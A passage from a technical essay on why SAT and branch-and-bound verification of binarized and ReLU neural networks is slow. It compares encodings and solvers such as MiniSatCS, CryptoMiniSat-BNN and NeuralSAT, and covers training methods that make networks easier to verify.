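The advantage of cardinality networks over sequential counters depends on the threshold. Ignoring constant factors, the encoding of a neuron with 500 inputs and a threshold of 250 has a size of 125,000 with a sequential counter and about 32,000 with a cardinality network. At a threshold of 3, the sizes are almost equal. Jia and Rinard compared both encodings in the SAT solver MiniSat on two digit networks they had trained to be easy to verify. The cardinality network was faster on the smaller network, with a mean of 0.034 seconds against 0.060, but slower on the larger one, with 0.388 seconds against 0.242. They point out that the theoretical advantage is small at low thresholds. Cheng and colleagues also tried sorting networks and found no benefit in their first tests.

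Baluta and colleagues mention an even smaller encoding, which adds up the inputs as binary numbers and needs only O(n) variables and clauses. But the smallest formula is not always the easiest to solve, because propagation can miss simple consequences. This encoding is built from full adders, each of which takes three bits and outputs their sum as a two-digit binary number. If both digits are 0, all three bits must be 0. Yet the usual clauses for a full adder then require only that no two of the bits are true and that an even number of them are. Neither condition forces any single bit, so propagation stops. The solver has to guess that a bit is true and run into a conflict before it learns that the bit is false.

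### Sharing counts between neurons

Neurons in the same layer count the same signals, only with different weights. Where two neurons have the same weights, they do the same counting twice. Cheng and colleagues remove this duplication with "factoring". A factoring consists of a set I of neurons and a set J of inputs on which all the neurons in I have the same weights. The formula then counts the inputs in J once instead of once for each neuron, which saves

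(|I| − 1) × |J|

where the bars stand for the number of elements in each set. Their example has three neurons with six inputs:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| Neuron 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Neuron 3 | − | − | + | − | − | + |

Finding even the single best factoring is NP-hard, so Cheng and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It takes one neuron at a time and starts from one of that neuron's weights, such as neuron 1's weight at input 0. Only neuron 2 has the same weight there, so the algorithm collects every input where neurons 1 and 2 match. These are inputs 0, 2 and 3, for a saving of (2 − 1) × 3 = 3. It repeats this from neuron 1's other weights, finds nothing better, accepts the factoring and marks its weights as used. Neuron 2 then has only inputs 1, 4 and 5 left, and neuron 3 matches it on all three, which saves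 another 3. The formula now counts 12 inputs instead of 18. No pair of factorings could save more in this example, but the greedy algorithm doesn't guarantee the largest saving in general.

The solver answered seven of the 2017 queries in both encodings. Factoring made six of them 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast, roughly as expected if most of the time went into processing the formula. The effect was less regular on the harder queries. Factoring made the 60% query on MNIST 1 at least eight times as fast, but the 95% query on Traffic 2 took 31% longer. With only one run of each, luck may explain part of both results.

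For the network with layers of 1,000 neurons, where only the factored formulas fitted into memory, the encoding clearly was the problem.

### Building the count into the solver

MiniSatCS, which Jia and Rinard developed from MiniSat, stores each neuron as a single constraint and keeps a tally of how many of its inputs the search has already set to true or false. Two rules replace the counter's clauses:

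- *Inferring the output.* If enough inputs have known values, the output follows. In the five-input neuron, three agreements make y true and three disagreements make it false.
- *Inferring the inputs.* If the output and enough inputs have known values, the remaining inputs follow. If y is false and two inputs agree, the other three can't agree.

When one of these inferences contributes to a conflict, the solver writes down a clause that justifies it, such as ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ ∨ ¬a₃ ∨ y, which is one of the 20 clauses of the direct encoding. For a neuron with 100 inputs, the solver can search as if all 2 × 10²⁹ clauses were there while writing out only the few it uses.

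Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with three other solvers. MiniSat received clauses from sequential counters. RoundingSat reasons with linear inequalities, and Z3 is a general-purpose solver that also accepts them directly. Each solver checked 40 images per network with a one-hour limit. The table gives the mean and median times in seconds for four of the networks, two for digits and two for the small colour photographs in CIFAR10. The means count a timeout as one hour.

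| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.048 / 0.042 | 0.089 / 0.089 | 2.249 / 1.142 |
| Digits, large | 0.664 / 0.028 | 33.9 / 0.702 | 146.6 / 0.997 | 225.9 / 18.8 |
| Photographs, small | 0.267 / 0.006 | 0.361 / 0.098 | 411.6 / 117.6 | 327.3 / 50.0 |
| Photographs, large | 1.415 / 0.048 | 19.2 / 0.858 | 3,515 / 3,600 | 168.1 / 69.5 |

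MiniSatCS had the lowest mean time in every reported comparison. On the large digit network, MiniSat took 340 times as long on average. On another large network, MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 always timed out, while MiniSatCS had a median time of 0.052 seconds.

The encoding may not account for the whole difference between MiniSatCS and MiniSat. Jia and Rinard also changed how MiniSatCS chooses truth values. They made it choose at random and turned off phase saving (reusing the last value a variable had) because this was faster on BNNs. They ran MiniSat unmodified.

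Reviewers of Jia and Rinard's paper asked whether existing solvers could have achieved the same speed-up. RoundingSat comes closest to an answer. It needs only two inequalities per neuron, which for the five-input example are

a₁ + … + a₅ ≥ 3y  and  a₁ + … + a₅ ≤ 2 + 3y

If y is 1, the left inequality requires at least three agreements, and if y is 0, the right one allows at most two. RoundingSat was much faster than MiniSat on all four networks in the table, but its mean time was 1.35 to about 86 times that of MiniSatCS across all the comparisons.

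Building the count into the solver made the queries much faster but did not make their times more even. On the large digit network, the mean solving time is 24 times the median for MiniSatCS and 12 times the median for MiniSat. MiniSatCS also timed out on 70% of the images for a digit network of the same design that Jia and Rinard had trained without lowering its thresholds. So the encoding explains much of the solving time, but not why one image takes so much longer than another on the same network.

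### The 2025 comparison

Yang and colleagues built the same idea into CryptoMiniSat, the solver that Cheng and colleagues had used. Their version, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, tracks how many of each neuron's inputs are true and how many have no value yet. If the output is true but the two counts add up to less than the threshold, there is a conflict. If they add up to exactly the threshold, every input without a value must be true.

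CryptoMiniSat-BNN also learns from shorter clauses than MiniSatCS. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 50 has a false output but 60 true inputs. MiniSatCS lists all 60 inputs in the conflict clause, whereas CryptoMiniSat-BNN lists only 50, which is enough for a contradiction. Each omitted literal doubles the number of assignments the clause excludes, so the shorter clause excludes 1,024 times as many.

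Yang and colleagues first compared solvers on the 125 unsatisfiable queries in their benchmark, requiring proofs and allowing 500 seconds per query. They encoded the networks as clauses for CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, and as inequalities for RoundingSat.

| | CaDiCaL | RoundingSat | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 125 | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| PAR-2 | 478 s | 72 s | 16 s |
| Solved and proof checked | 77 | 67 | 124 |

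On the queries that both solvers in a pair answered, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times as fast as CaDiCaL and 3 times as fast as RoundingSat. RoundingSat's fall from 123 to 67 was due to the time needed to check its proofs rather than to find them.

Without proofs, CryptoMiniSat-BNN needed at most 75 seconds for any of the 960 queries in the full benchmark, and MiniSatCS needed up to 309.

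CaDiCaL's 48 timeouts are good evidence that the encoding matters, because the queries can't be very hard. According to Baluta and colleagues, who created the benchmark, no robustness query covers more than about 75 million images. Queries that allow at most two flipped bits cover only 5,051. The largest network has about 51,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights of +1 or −1, and a processor can handle 64 of these weights in one operation. Running the network on all 75 million images would therefore take about 60 billion operations, which a single processor core could finish in a few minutes.

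These queries did not require a stronger proof system than resolution. RoundingSat's advantage over CaDiCaL could have come from its stronger reasoning with cutting planes rather than from a better input format, but CryptoMiniSat-BNN learns ordinary clauses and did even better. A lack of short resolution proofs probably doesn't explain CaDiCaL's failures either. If a neuron is encoded as a sequential counter, resolution can derive any clause that CryptoMiniSat-BNN takes from it, in roughly 10,000 merges at worst for a neuron with 200 inputs, the most in this benchmark. CaDiCaL's clauses may have come from a different encoding, but a similar argument applies if that encoding propagates equally well.

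CaDiCaL and CryptoMiniSat-BNN differ in more than their input, so the table doesn't completely isolate the effect of the encoding. Yang and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which used the counting method ApproxMC to estimate how many adversarial images each query has. ApproxMC adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half, until few enough are left for a solver to list them all. With the neurons written as clauses, it finished 770 of the 960 counts. A version that used CryptoMiniSat-BNN finished 868 and left 92 unfinished. The counting method was essentially the same, so most of the improvement probably came from building the neurons into the solver.

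### Small networks and missing counts

The benchmark's networks are very small. Baluta and colleagues shrank the digit images to 10 by 10 pixels and made them black and white, so each network has only 100 input bits. They used four designs:

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76% |
| 50, 20 | 79% |
| 100, 50 | 80% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% |

The benchmark's networks have between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Traffic 2 has 2,352 input bits and about 1.7 million weights in its hidden layers, more than 30 times the parameter count of the largest benchmark network. A solver that solves every query in the benchmark could still fail on Traffic 2, whatever the encoding.

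A solver that reasons with cutting planes might suit the two-class queries better. If the two classes' weights differ at enough signals, the counting argument on the last layer settles the 95% query on Traffic 2. That argument is short in cutting planes, but in resolution it relies on variables for running counts, which MiniSatCS and CryptoMiniSat-BNN don't have. Without them, a clause that expresses the threshold of 475 out of 500 must include at least 26 signals and require at least one of them to agree with the class, because up to 25 may disagree. Such a clause excludes at most one in 2²⁶ of all signal patterns. To exclude every pattern with the last layer alone, the solver would need at least 2²⁶ of these clauses, or about 67 million.

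The solver could still find a shorter proof that uses the earlier layers. If it doesn't, RoundingSat should beat CryptoMiniSat-BNN on the 95% query, the reverse of their order in the 2025 benchmark. No one seems to have published a test of this.

Trying another encoding is an easy remedy because neither the network nor the property has to change. An engineer with a stuck query could run it simultaneously on a solver with built-in neurons and on one that uses cutting planes. Both encodings that failed on the 60% query for Traffic 2 translated counting circuits into clauses, so their failure is weak evidence of how either of these solvers would do.

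## The view that the trained network is at fault

Jia and Rinard trained two digit-recognition networks with the same layers, similar shares of zero weights, and test accuracies between 97% and 98%. They checked both with the same solver and encoding. Robustness queries took 756 seconds on average for one network and 0.002 seconds for the other.

If the networks differ only in their weights and thresholds, these must account for most of the gap in solving time. On this view, training can produce a network from which the solver can deduce little, and another training method can produce an equally accurate network that is easy to verify. The remedy is to train networks for verification from the start.

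### Neurons that stay undetermined

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and its output is true if at least 50 of them agree with their weights. The solver can infer the output only once 50 inputs agree or 51 disagree. If it sets the inputs at random, it has to set about 93 of them on average. With a threshold of 3, it has to set about 6. Until the solver has inferred the output, it can't use it to deduce anything in the next layer, so conflicts come late.

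A low threshold also helps the solver reason backwards from a false output. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 3, two agreements force the other 98 inputs to disagree, whereas with a threshold of 50 the solver needs 49 agreements before it can infer the other 51. A low threshold does not help when the output is true, because with a threshold of 3 the solver can infer nothing about the remaining inputs until 97 disagree.

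Jia and Rinard point out that a neuron's output is hardest to predict when its threshold is half the number of inputs. If the inputs were independent coin flips, the neuron with threshold 50 would output true 54% of the time, and the one with threshold 3 would output false about four times in 10²⁷. A neuron that almost always gives the same output would be useless for classification, so a network with low thresholds needs neurons with few inputs, or inputs that rarely agree.

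Dense weights make the problem worse because every non-zero weight adds an input to the count. Like high thresholds, they also make the formula larger. In a sequential counter for 100 inputs, lowering the threshold from 50 to 3 cuts the number of extra variables from about 2,500 to about 290.

### Removing weights and fixing neurons

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests several changes to the training of a network with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The network has 623,000 weights, all +1 or −1 in the unmodified version.

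During training, each of these weights is the sign of an underlying real number. With "ternary quantization", a weight becomes 0 if that number's absolute value is below a cutoff of 0.03 or 0.04, and the neuron no longer counts that input. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the underlying numbers, can push more of them below the cutoff.

Their other change, stabilization, aims at neurons whose output is the same for every allowed input. Training computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's sum. If both have the same sign, the output can't change, and a constant can replace the neuron in the formula. To encourage this, training adds the following term to the loss, the quantity it tries to minimise:

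−tanh(1 + l × u)

The term is almost +1 for l = −4 and u = 6, and almost −1 for l = 2 and u = 6. On average, about 40% of the neurons became stable.

The table gives the test accuracy, the number of non-zero weights in thousands and the average number of clauses in thousands at ε = 5.

| Training | Digits | Clothes | Picture background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.5% / 623 / – | 82.1% / 623 / – | 74.3% / 623 / – |
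| Ternary | 96.4% / 32 / 224 | 84.1% / 37 / 116 | 78.2% / 41 / 80 |
| Ternary, stabilized | 95.9% / 32 / 146 | 83.2% / 37 / 58 | 78.3% / 38 / 36 |
| Ternary, L1 | 96.0% / 20 / 20 | 83.7% / 35 / 115 | 78.4% / 36 / 53 |
| Ternary, L1, stabilized | 95.2% / 20 / 33 | 82.9% / 37 / 33 | 80.0% / 34 / 28 |

Ternary quantization removed more than 90% of the weights and lowered accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy improved on two datasets. All the changes together lowered the digit network's accuracy by 1.3 points.

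Narodytska and colleagues then ran Glucose on robustness queries for 100 images per dataset, with a limit of 100 seconds and values of ε from 1 to 20. Glucose solved none of the queries for the unmodified networks, mostly because memory ran out. For the modified networks, it solved at least 95% of the queries in every setting but one. Stabilization alone made Glucose three to six times as fast.

Part of that speed-up may come from a change in the answers. On digits at ε = 5, adding stabilization to the network with the L1 penalty raised the number of images with an adversarial example from 13 to 43 out of 100. The solver can stop early when a query is satisfiable, so the stabilized network may be quicker to check partly because it is less robust. It is quicker even though its formula is larger, with 33,000 clauses instead of 20,000.

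### Where the zero weights are

Both digit networks at the start of this section have mostly zero weights. Jia and Rinard trained the slow one with ternary quantization, which left 81% of its weights at zero, and the fast one with their own method, BinMask, which left 84%.

BinMask gives each weight a second trainable number M, called a mask. The network uses

sign(W) × (sign(M) + 1) / 2

The second factor is 1 if M is positive and 0 if it is negative. Training can therefore set a weight's sign, +1 or −1, independently of whether the weight is kept. In ternary quantization, the single number W determines both.

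The total share of zeros hides a large difference between the layers. The first two layers are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image. From the layer sizes one can work out how many inputs a neuron has on average, ignoring the edges of the image:

| Layer | Neurons | Zero weights, ternary | Zero weights, BinMask | Inputs per neuron, ternary | Inputs per neuron, BinMask |
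|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 16% | 91% | 13 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1,568 | 40% | 90% | 154 | 26 |
| 3 | 100 | 84% | 83% | 251 | 267 |
| 4 | 10 | 36% | 92% | 64 | 8 |

The third layer contains 94% of the weights, so it largely determines the total, but it has only 100 neurons. The second layer has few weights, but the network reuses them to produce 1,568 neurons, each of which counts about 154 signals in the ternary network. Across all layers, the ternary network's neurons count about 309,000 signals, compared with 71,000 for BinMask.

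Six of the 40 queries on the ternary network reached the one-hour limit, while the slowest query on the BinMask network took 0.007 seconds. A formula four times as large wouldn't normally take hundreds of thousands of times as long to solve, so the extra inputs probably made the search itself harder. The gap was smaller on colour photographs, where BinMask reduced the mean solving time from 0.267 to 0.003 seconds. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 55.2%.

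### Penalising high thresholds

BinMask wasn't enough to make properties of a larger network with four convolutional layers quick to solve. With either method, 86% of the weights were zero and the mean solve time on digits was over 2,500 seconds, counting timeouts as one hour. The average threshold was 115 in one network and 119 in the other.

Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty they call cardinality bound decay. For a neuron with threshold b, it adds

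η × max(b − 5, 0)

to the loss, where η sets the strength. At η = 10⁻⁴, a threshold of 50 costs 0.0045 and a threshold of 3 costs nothing. (They write each neuron as "at most b", but swapping the inputs for their negations turns one form into the other.)

They combined the penalty with BinMask and with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it. The results for 40 images per network were:

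| Digits, η | Mean threshold | Mean time | Longest time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,442.698 s | 3,600 s (limit) | 98.88% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 | 32.776 s | 1,287.739 s | 97.37% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 0.040 s | 96.97% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 0.012 s | 96.26% |

| Photographs, η | Mean threshold | Mean time | Longest time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123.8 | 206.037 s | 3,600 s (limit) | 53.91% |
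| 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 0.019 s | 40.80% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 0.013 s | 38.75% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 0.014 s | 35.17% |

The digit network with one slow image out of 40 used η = 10⁻⁵. With ten times the penalty, the slowest query took 0.04 seconds and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower.

For photographs, even the weakest penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 points, and the strongest lowered it by almost 19. The penalty did make the network more robust. Under an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step to mislead it, the network classified between 25% and 27% of test images correctly, up from 15% without the penalty. A user who cares mainly about ordinary accuracy would still consider the drop in accuracy large.

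The highest threshold seems to matter as well as the average. Jia and Rinard also applied the penalty to large digit networks without adversarial training:

| Training | Mean threshold | Highest threshold | Mean time | Timeouts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary, penalty | 4.3 | 146.3 | 886 s | 20% | 95.58% |
| Ternary, ten times the penalty | 3.2 | 157.7 | 342 s | 5% | 92.91% |
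| BinMask, penalty | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.664 s | 0% | 96.88% |

The ternary network with the stronger penalty has the lowest average threshold, yet its queries took about 500 times as long as those for BinMask. Perhaps a few neurons with high thresholds are enough to slow the search. But each row describes one trained network, and the networks differ in other ways too.

Lower thresholds also helped other solvers. MiniSat and Z3 both failed on a large photograph network trained without the penalty. When the network was trained with the penalty, MiniSat took 0.224 seconds on average and Z3 took 0.768. Solver-friendly training therefore helps even without a solver like MiniSatCS that handles counts directly.

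*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) goes further and removes the counts from the hidden layers. It studies networks that learn an arrangement of Boolean gates instead of multiplying signals by weights, and gives a SAT encoding for them. A gate with two inputs needs at most four clauses, and one input is often enough to determine its output. For example, an "and" gate outputs false if either input is false. The encoding covers fairness and global robustness, which concerns all possible inputs rather than small changes to one image.

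### One network, different queries

These experiments are strong evidence that training affects solve time, but they don't by themselves explain why some queries on the same network take longer than others. The 40% and 60% queries on Traffic 2 use the same weights, so anyone who holds this view must explain the difference by how many neurons each query leaves undetermined.

In a robustness query, the number of possible input patterns depends on the image and on ε, the most that each pixel can change. The networks of Narodytska and colleagues first turn each pixel into a bit by comparing it with a threshold for that pixel. Suppose the threshold is 100 and ε is 5. A pixel of 120 can range from 115 to 125, so its bit is constant. A pixel of 98 can range from 93 to 103, so its bit is free. An image with 10 free bits has 1,024 possible input patterns, while one with 40 has about a trillion.

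A larger ε can only free more bits. This fits the times Jia and Rinard measured on one small digit network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1. The mean time rose from 0.0004 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 0.0713 seconds at ε = 0.3. When they trained the same design to resist changes of up to 0.3, queries at ε = 0.3 took only 0.0006 seconds. They suggest that a robust network reacts less to input changes, which lets the solver learn simpler clauses.

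But these are averages over many images. Neither paper compares the number of undetermined neurons with the solve time image by image. This comparison would be easy, because computing bounds layer by layer before the search begins gives the number of neurons that are certainly stable. If Jia and Rinard's slow image left far more neurons undetermined than the other 39 did, that would support this view.

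When Narodytska and colleagues gave the same robustness queries to CPLEX, a solver for integer linear programs, solving times on two of the three datasets peaked at middle values of ε and fell at larger ones. The number of undetermined neurons can't fall as ε grows, so it doesn't explain the decline. The flip-point explanation fits the decline, since almost every image has an adversarial example at large ε. The SAT solver's times showed no such peak, although averaging over images with different flip points could have hidden one.

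The number of undetermined neurons can also overstate the difficulty. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) contains an example, the problem of deciding whether covering a rectangle of an image can change its label. This problem is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value, but solvable in polynomial time if all the covered pixels must have the same value.

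For a given rectangle, the sum in each first-layer neuron is then m × c + q, where m and q are constants. As c increases, each neuron's output changes at most once, so 500 first-layer neurons give at most 500 values of c at which an output changes. Running the network at each of these values and once in every gap below, between and above them covers every case in at most 1,001 runs. (The published algorithm tests only the lowest gap, so it can miss a pattern that occurs in another.) Even if all 500 neurons are undetermined, together they can produce at most 1,001 patterns instead of 2⁵⁰⁰.

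In the two-class queries on Traffic 2, all 2,352 input bits are free at every threshold, so changing the threshold changes the score constraints but not the allowed inputs. At 95%, once 25 of the 500 signals disagree with a class, the solver can infer all the others. It needs 200 disagreements at 60% and 300 at 40%. The solver still finished the 40% query easily, probably because so many inputs satisfy it, although these deductions alone would make it the hardest of the three.

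### Networks that have to stay as they are

Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that access to the training procedure is a strong assumption. An engineer who has to verify a network already in a car can't use their method, because a retrained network may give different answers on the same images, and a proof about it doesn't carry over to the original. This engineer needs a better solver or encoding, such as the one in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, which works on the existing weights.

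While a network is still in development, an engineer can check it for signs that a solver may struggle. Before running the solver, the engineer can list every neuron's threshold and number of inputs, then look for layers with dense weights and single neurons with very high thresholds. Whether retraining is worthwhile then depends mostly on how much accuracy is lost, which was a little for digits and a lot for photographs. The published tests of these training methods all use robustness queries, so they don't show how much retraining Traffic 2 would help with its 60% query.

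## Stuck queries in verifiers for ReLU networks

A SAT solver can't take an ordinary ReLU network as input, because its signals are real numbers. But verifiers for ReLU networks can search in much the same way, and they get stuck too. Their developers have also published experiments that weren't reported with the BNN timings, such as running the same queries with and without restarts.

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming can check fairly quickly whether any allowed input produces the unwanted behaviour. The problem is hard because n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of states.

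### A search over neurons that are on or off

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes a verifier called NeuralSAT. It has one Boolean variable per neuron, which is true if the neuron is on. After each decision, NeuralSAT computes linear bounds on the output to see whether the unwanted behaviour is still possible. If it isn't, NeuralSAT treats this as a conflict and learns a clause from it.

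Their example has two inputs, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)

x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1, and the property is that x₅ is never positive. NeuralSAT proves it in four steps:

1. Before any decision, x₃ is at least 0 and x₄ is at most 2, so x₅ is at most 1. This doesn't settle the query.
2. NeuralSAT decides that x₄ is off. Then x₅ is at most −1, which is a conflict, and NeuralSAT learns that x₄ must be on.
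3. If x₄ is on, then x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. This keeps the sum inside x₃ at 0.5 or more, so x₃ must be on too. The bound on x₅ falls to −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, which is still not low enough.
4. With both neurons on, x₅ equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. Its largest value is −0.5, so the property holds.

A single decision was enough to cover all four combinations.

The bound in step 3 is too high by 1 because it combines the smallest value of x₃, which occurs at x₂ = 0, with the largest value of x₄, which occurs at x₂ = 2. No input produces both. In a deep network, errors like this build up from layer to layer, so the verifier has to fix the state of more neurons before the bounds can close a branch.

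The bounds matter so much because NeuralSAT's Boolean formula starts with only clauses such as "x₃ is on or x₃ is off", which are always true. All of the solver's information about the network comes from the bounds and the clauses it learns. In a BNN query, by contrast, the clauses describe the whole network, and propagation can use them immediately.

### Which queries get stuck

Much of the data on ReLU verifiers comes from the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer counted the queries from the 2022 benchmarks that no verifier had solved, either in the competition or in their own tests:

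| Network | Hidden neurons | Queries | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 512 | 30 | 0 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 1,024 | 30 | 4 |
| Digits, 6 layers | 1,536 | 30 | 9 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 16,634 | 56 | 4 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 49,402 | 82 | 4 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 62,464 | 65 | 4 |
| Photographs, residual A | 11,364 | 72 | 40 |
| Photographs, residual B | 11,364 | 72 | 33 |

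(A residual network has extra connections that skip over some of its layers.)

Among the digit networks, the deeper ones have more unsolved queries. Across designs, size is a poor predictor of how many queries go unsolved. The network with 62,464 neurons has four unsolved queries out of 65, while a residual network less than a fifth of its size has 40 out of 72. The number of clauses was a similarly poor predictor in the BNN experiments of Narodytska and colleagues.

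The table lists 98 unsolved queries in total. Duong, Xu and colleagues used the same benchmarks in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) and listed 94, because some verifier had proved the property in the other four. So most of these queries stayed unsolved even as the verifiers improved.

For a harder test, Duong, Xu and colleagues generated 38 variants of a digit network and combined each with 16 robustness properties, for 608 queries. They ran two leading branch-and-bound verifiers, αβ-CROWN and MN-BaB, on each query for 200 seconds and removed every query that either one solved. This eliminated about 85% of the queries and left 90. Of those, 51 turned out to be unsatisfiable, and no verifier could solve the other 39, about 6% of the original set, within 900 seconds.

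None of the 51 answers was satisfiable, whereas in Amir and colleagues' experiment Marabou took far longer on satisfiable queries. One likely reason is that most high-performing verifiers now begin with an adversarial attack, which quickly searches for an input that violates the property without attempting a proof. Satisfiable queries that the attack solves never reach the slow part of the program.

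Some queries also seem to be hard for a whole family of verifiers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, compared a newer version of their verifier with αβ-CROWN on 12 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024, allowing 500 seconds per query. αβ-CROWN solved every query in seven of the benchmarks but only 43.9% of those in the Cora benchmark. Going by the published percentages, it left about 290 queries unsolved in total, about 200 of them in Cora.

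The older and newer versions of NeuralSAT, and αβ-CROWN with both default and tuned settings, each found 24 proofs and 134 counterexamples on Cora. The two programs search differently but use the same library to compute bounds. If those bounds are too loose on the Cora networks, a better order of decisions may not help much. The published results don't include a test of this.

### Restarts make learned clauses useful

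Suppose a verifier decides that neuron 1 is off, then that neuron 3 is off, and the bounds close this branch. The verifier can then learn the clause "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on", but this clause can't close any other branch in the same search tree. Every other branch differs from the closed one in at least one of the two decisions, so it already satisfies the clause.

The clause becomes useful if the verifier restarts and makes its decisions in a different order. If it first decides that neuron 3 is off, the clause forces neuron 1 to be on, and the verifier doesn't have to compute bounds for the case where neuron 1 is off. The clause can also help in the original tree if the verifier can shorten it, for instance by showing that neuron 3 must be on whether neuron 1 is on or off.

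NeuralSAT restarts after a set number of branches or amount of time, such as 300 branches or 50 seconds. It keeps the learned clauses and avoids the decision order of earlier attempts. In an experiment by Duong and colleagues with a limit of 1,800 seconds, NeuralSAT solved 58 of 60 queries with restarts and 38 without.

This is a large effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the learned clauses, because no version of NeuralSAT restarted without keeping them. The new decision order alone may have been enough to solve some of the 20 extra queries. Duong and colleagues think restarts would do little for a verifier that doesn't learn clauses, since no information would carry over. That seems too pessimistic in general, because restarts made Satz much faster in the experiments of Gomes and colleagues, and Satz didn't learn clauses.

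The 20 queries don't require restarts either. αβ-CROWN, which doesn't learn clauses in this way, solved two more queries on the same benchmark than NeuralSAT with restarts. However, αβ-CROWN's developers had tuned its settings, while NeuralSAT's developers had not.

Duong and colleagues also argue that clause learning becomes more powerful as networks grow. On a network with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses contained 16 literals on average. A clause of that length excludes

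2^(62,464 − 16) = 2^62,448

combinations of neuron states. The number is enormous, but it is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, and the fraction would be the same for a network with 100 neurons. If every clause had 16 literals, the verifier would need at least 65,536 of them to exclude everything. Many of the excluded combinations also can't occur for any input, so ruling them out saves less work than the count suggests. The length of the clause is a better measure of its value than the number of combinations it excludes.

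### Fixing neurons whose state is already settled

Narodytska and colleagues used stabilization during training to produce networks in which more neurons have a constant output. VeriStable, which Duong, Xu and colleagues built on NeuralSAT, instead looks for such neurons during the search, without changing the weights. An engineer can therefore use it on a network that must not be changed.

A neuron that can be on or off over the full range of inputs may have only one possible state once the verifier has made a few decisions. Fast bounds are often too loose to show this, so VeriStable selects up to 64 undecided neurons whose upper or lower bound is closest to zero and computes tighter bounds for them with an optimization program. If the tighter bounds show that a neuron's sum can't change sign, VeriStable fixes the neuron's state and doesn't have to branch on it.

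The worked example has four hidden neurons and two outputs. To prove that the first output is always larger than the second, the verifier needs a positive lower bound on the first minus the second. The fast bounds place one neuron's sum between −0.16 and 0.9. The tighter bounds are 0.0 and 0.9, so the neuron counts as on, and the number of on/off combinations falls from 16 to 8. The lower bound on the output difference also rises, from −0.1663 to −0.0942.

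VeriStable then branches on another neuron. If that neuron is off, the bound on the difference is 0.0001, which is just enough to close the branch. If it is on, the bound is −0.0941 and VeriStable has to branch again. In this example, slightly looser bounds would have left both branches open.

VeriStable also processes branches in parallel, up to 4,000 in these experiments, and it can restart. Duong, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the three changes on the 51 hard queries, with a 900-second limit. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the published averages count each timeout as 900 seconds.

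| Version | Solved, out of 51 | Mean with timeouts | Mean when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s | 484 s |
| Fixing neurons | 6 | 833 s | 333 s |
| Parallel | 14 | 713 s | 220 s |
| Parallel, restarts | 17 | 741 s | 423 s |
| Parallel, fixing neurons | 38 | 431 s | 270 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s | 295 s |

With neuron fixing, NeuralSAT solved only two more queries, but the parallel version solved 24 more. Duong and colleagues explain that fixing neurons narrows the search tree, so a parallel search covers more of it at each step. They also found that VeriStable fixes more neurons early in the search than later. Fixing neurons early helps most because a neuron fixed near the top of the tree saves a decision in every branch below it.

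These results support the view that undetermined neurons make queries slow. The networks and properties are the same in every row, so the improvement can't come from an easier network or a changed answer, as it could in the training experiments. But the tighter bounds also help close branches directly, as they nearly did in the worked example, and the table doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of having fewer neurons to branch on.

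Adding restarts to the parallel version solved three more queries but raised the mean time from 713 to 741 seconds. The increase must come from the 14 queries that the parallel version could already solve. Duong and colleagues attribute it to the three newly solved queries, because their times include the search before the restart, but those queries had previously timed out and counted as 900 seconds each, so solving them could only lower the mean. The total rose by about 1,400 seconds, so the other 14 queries took at least 100 seconds longer on average with restarts, presumably because a restart threw away progress on searches that were going well.

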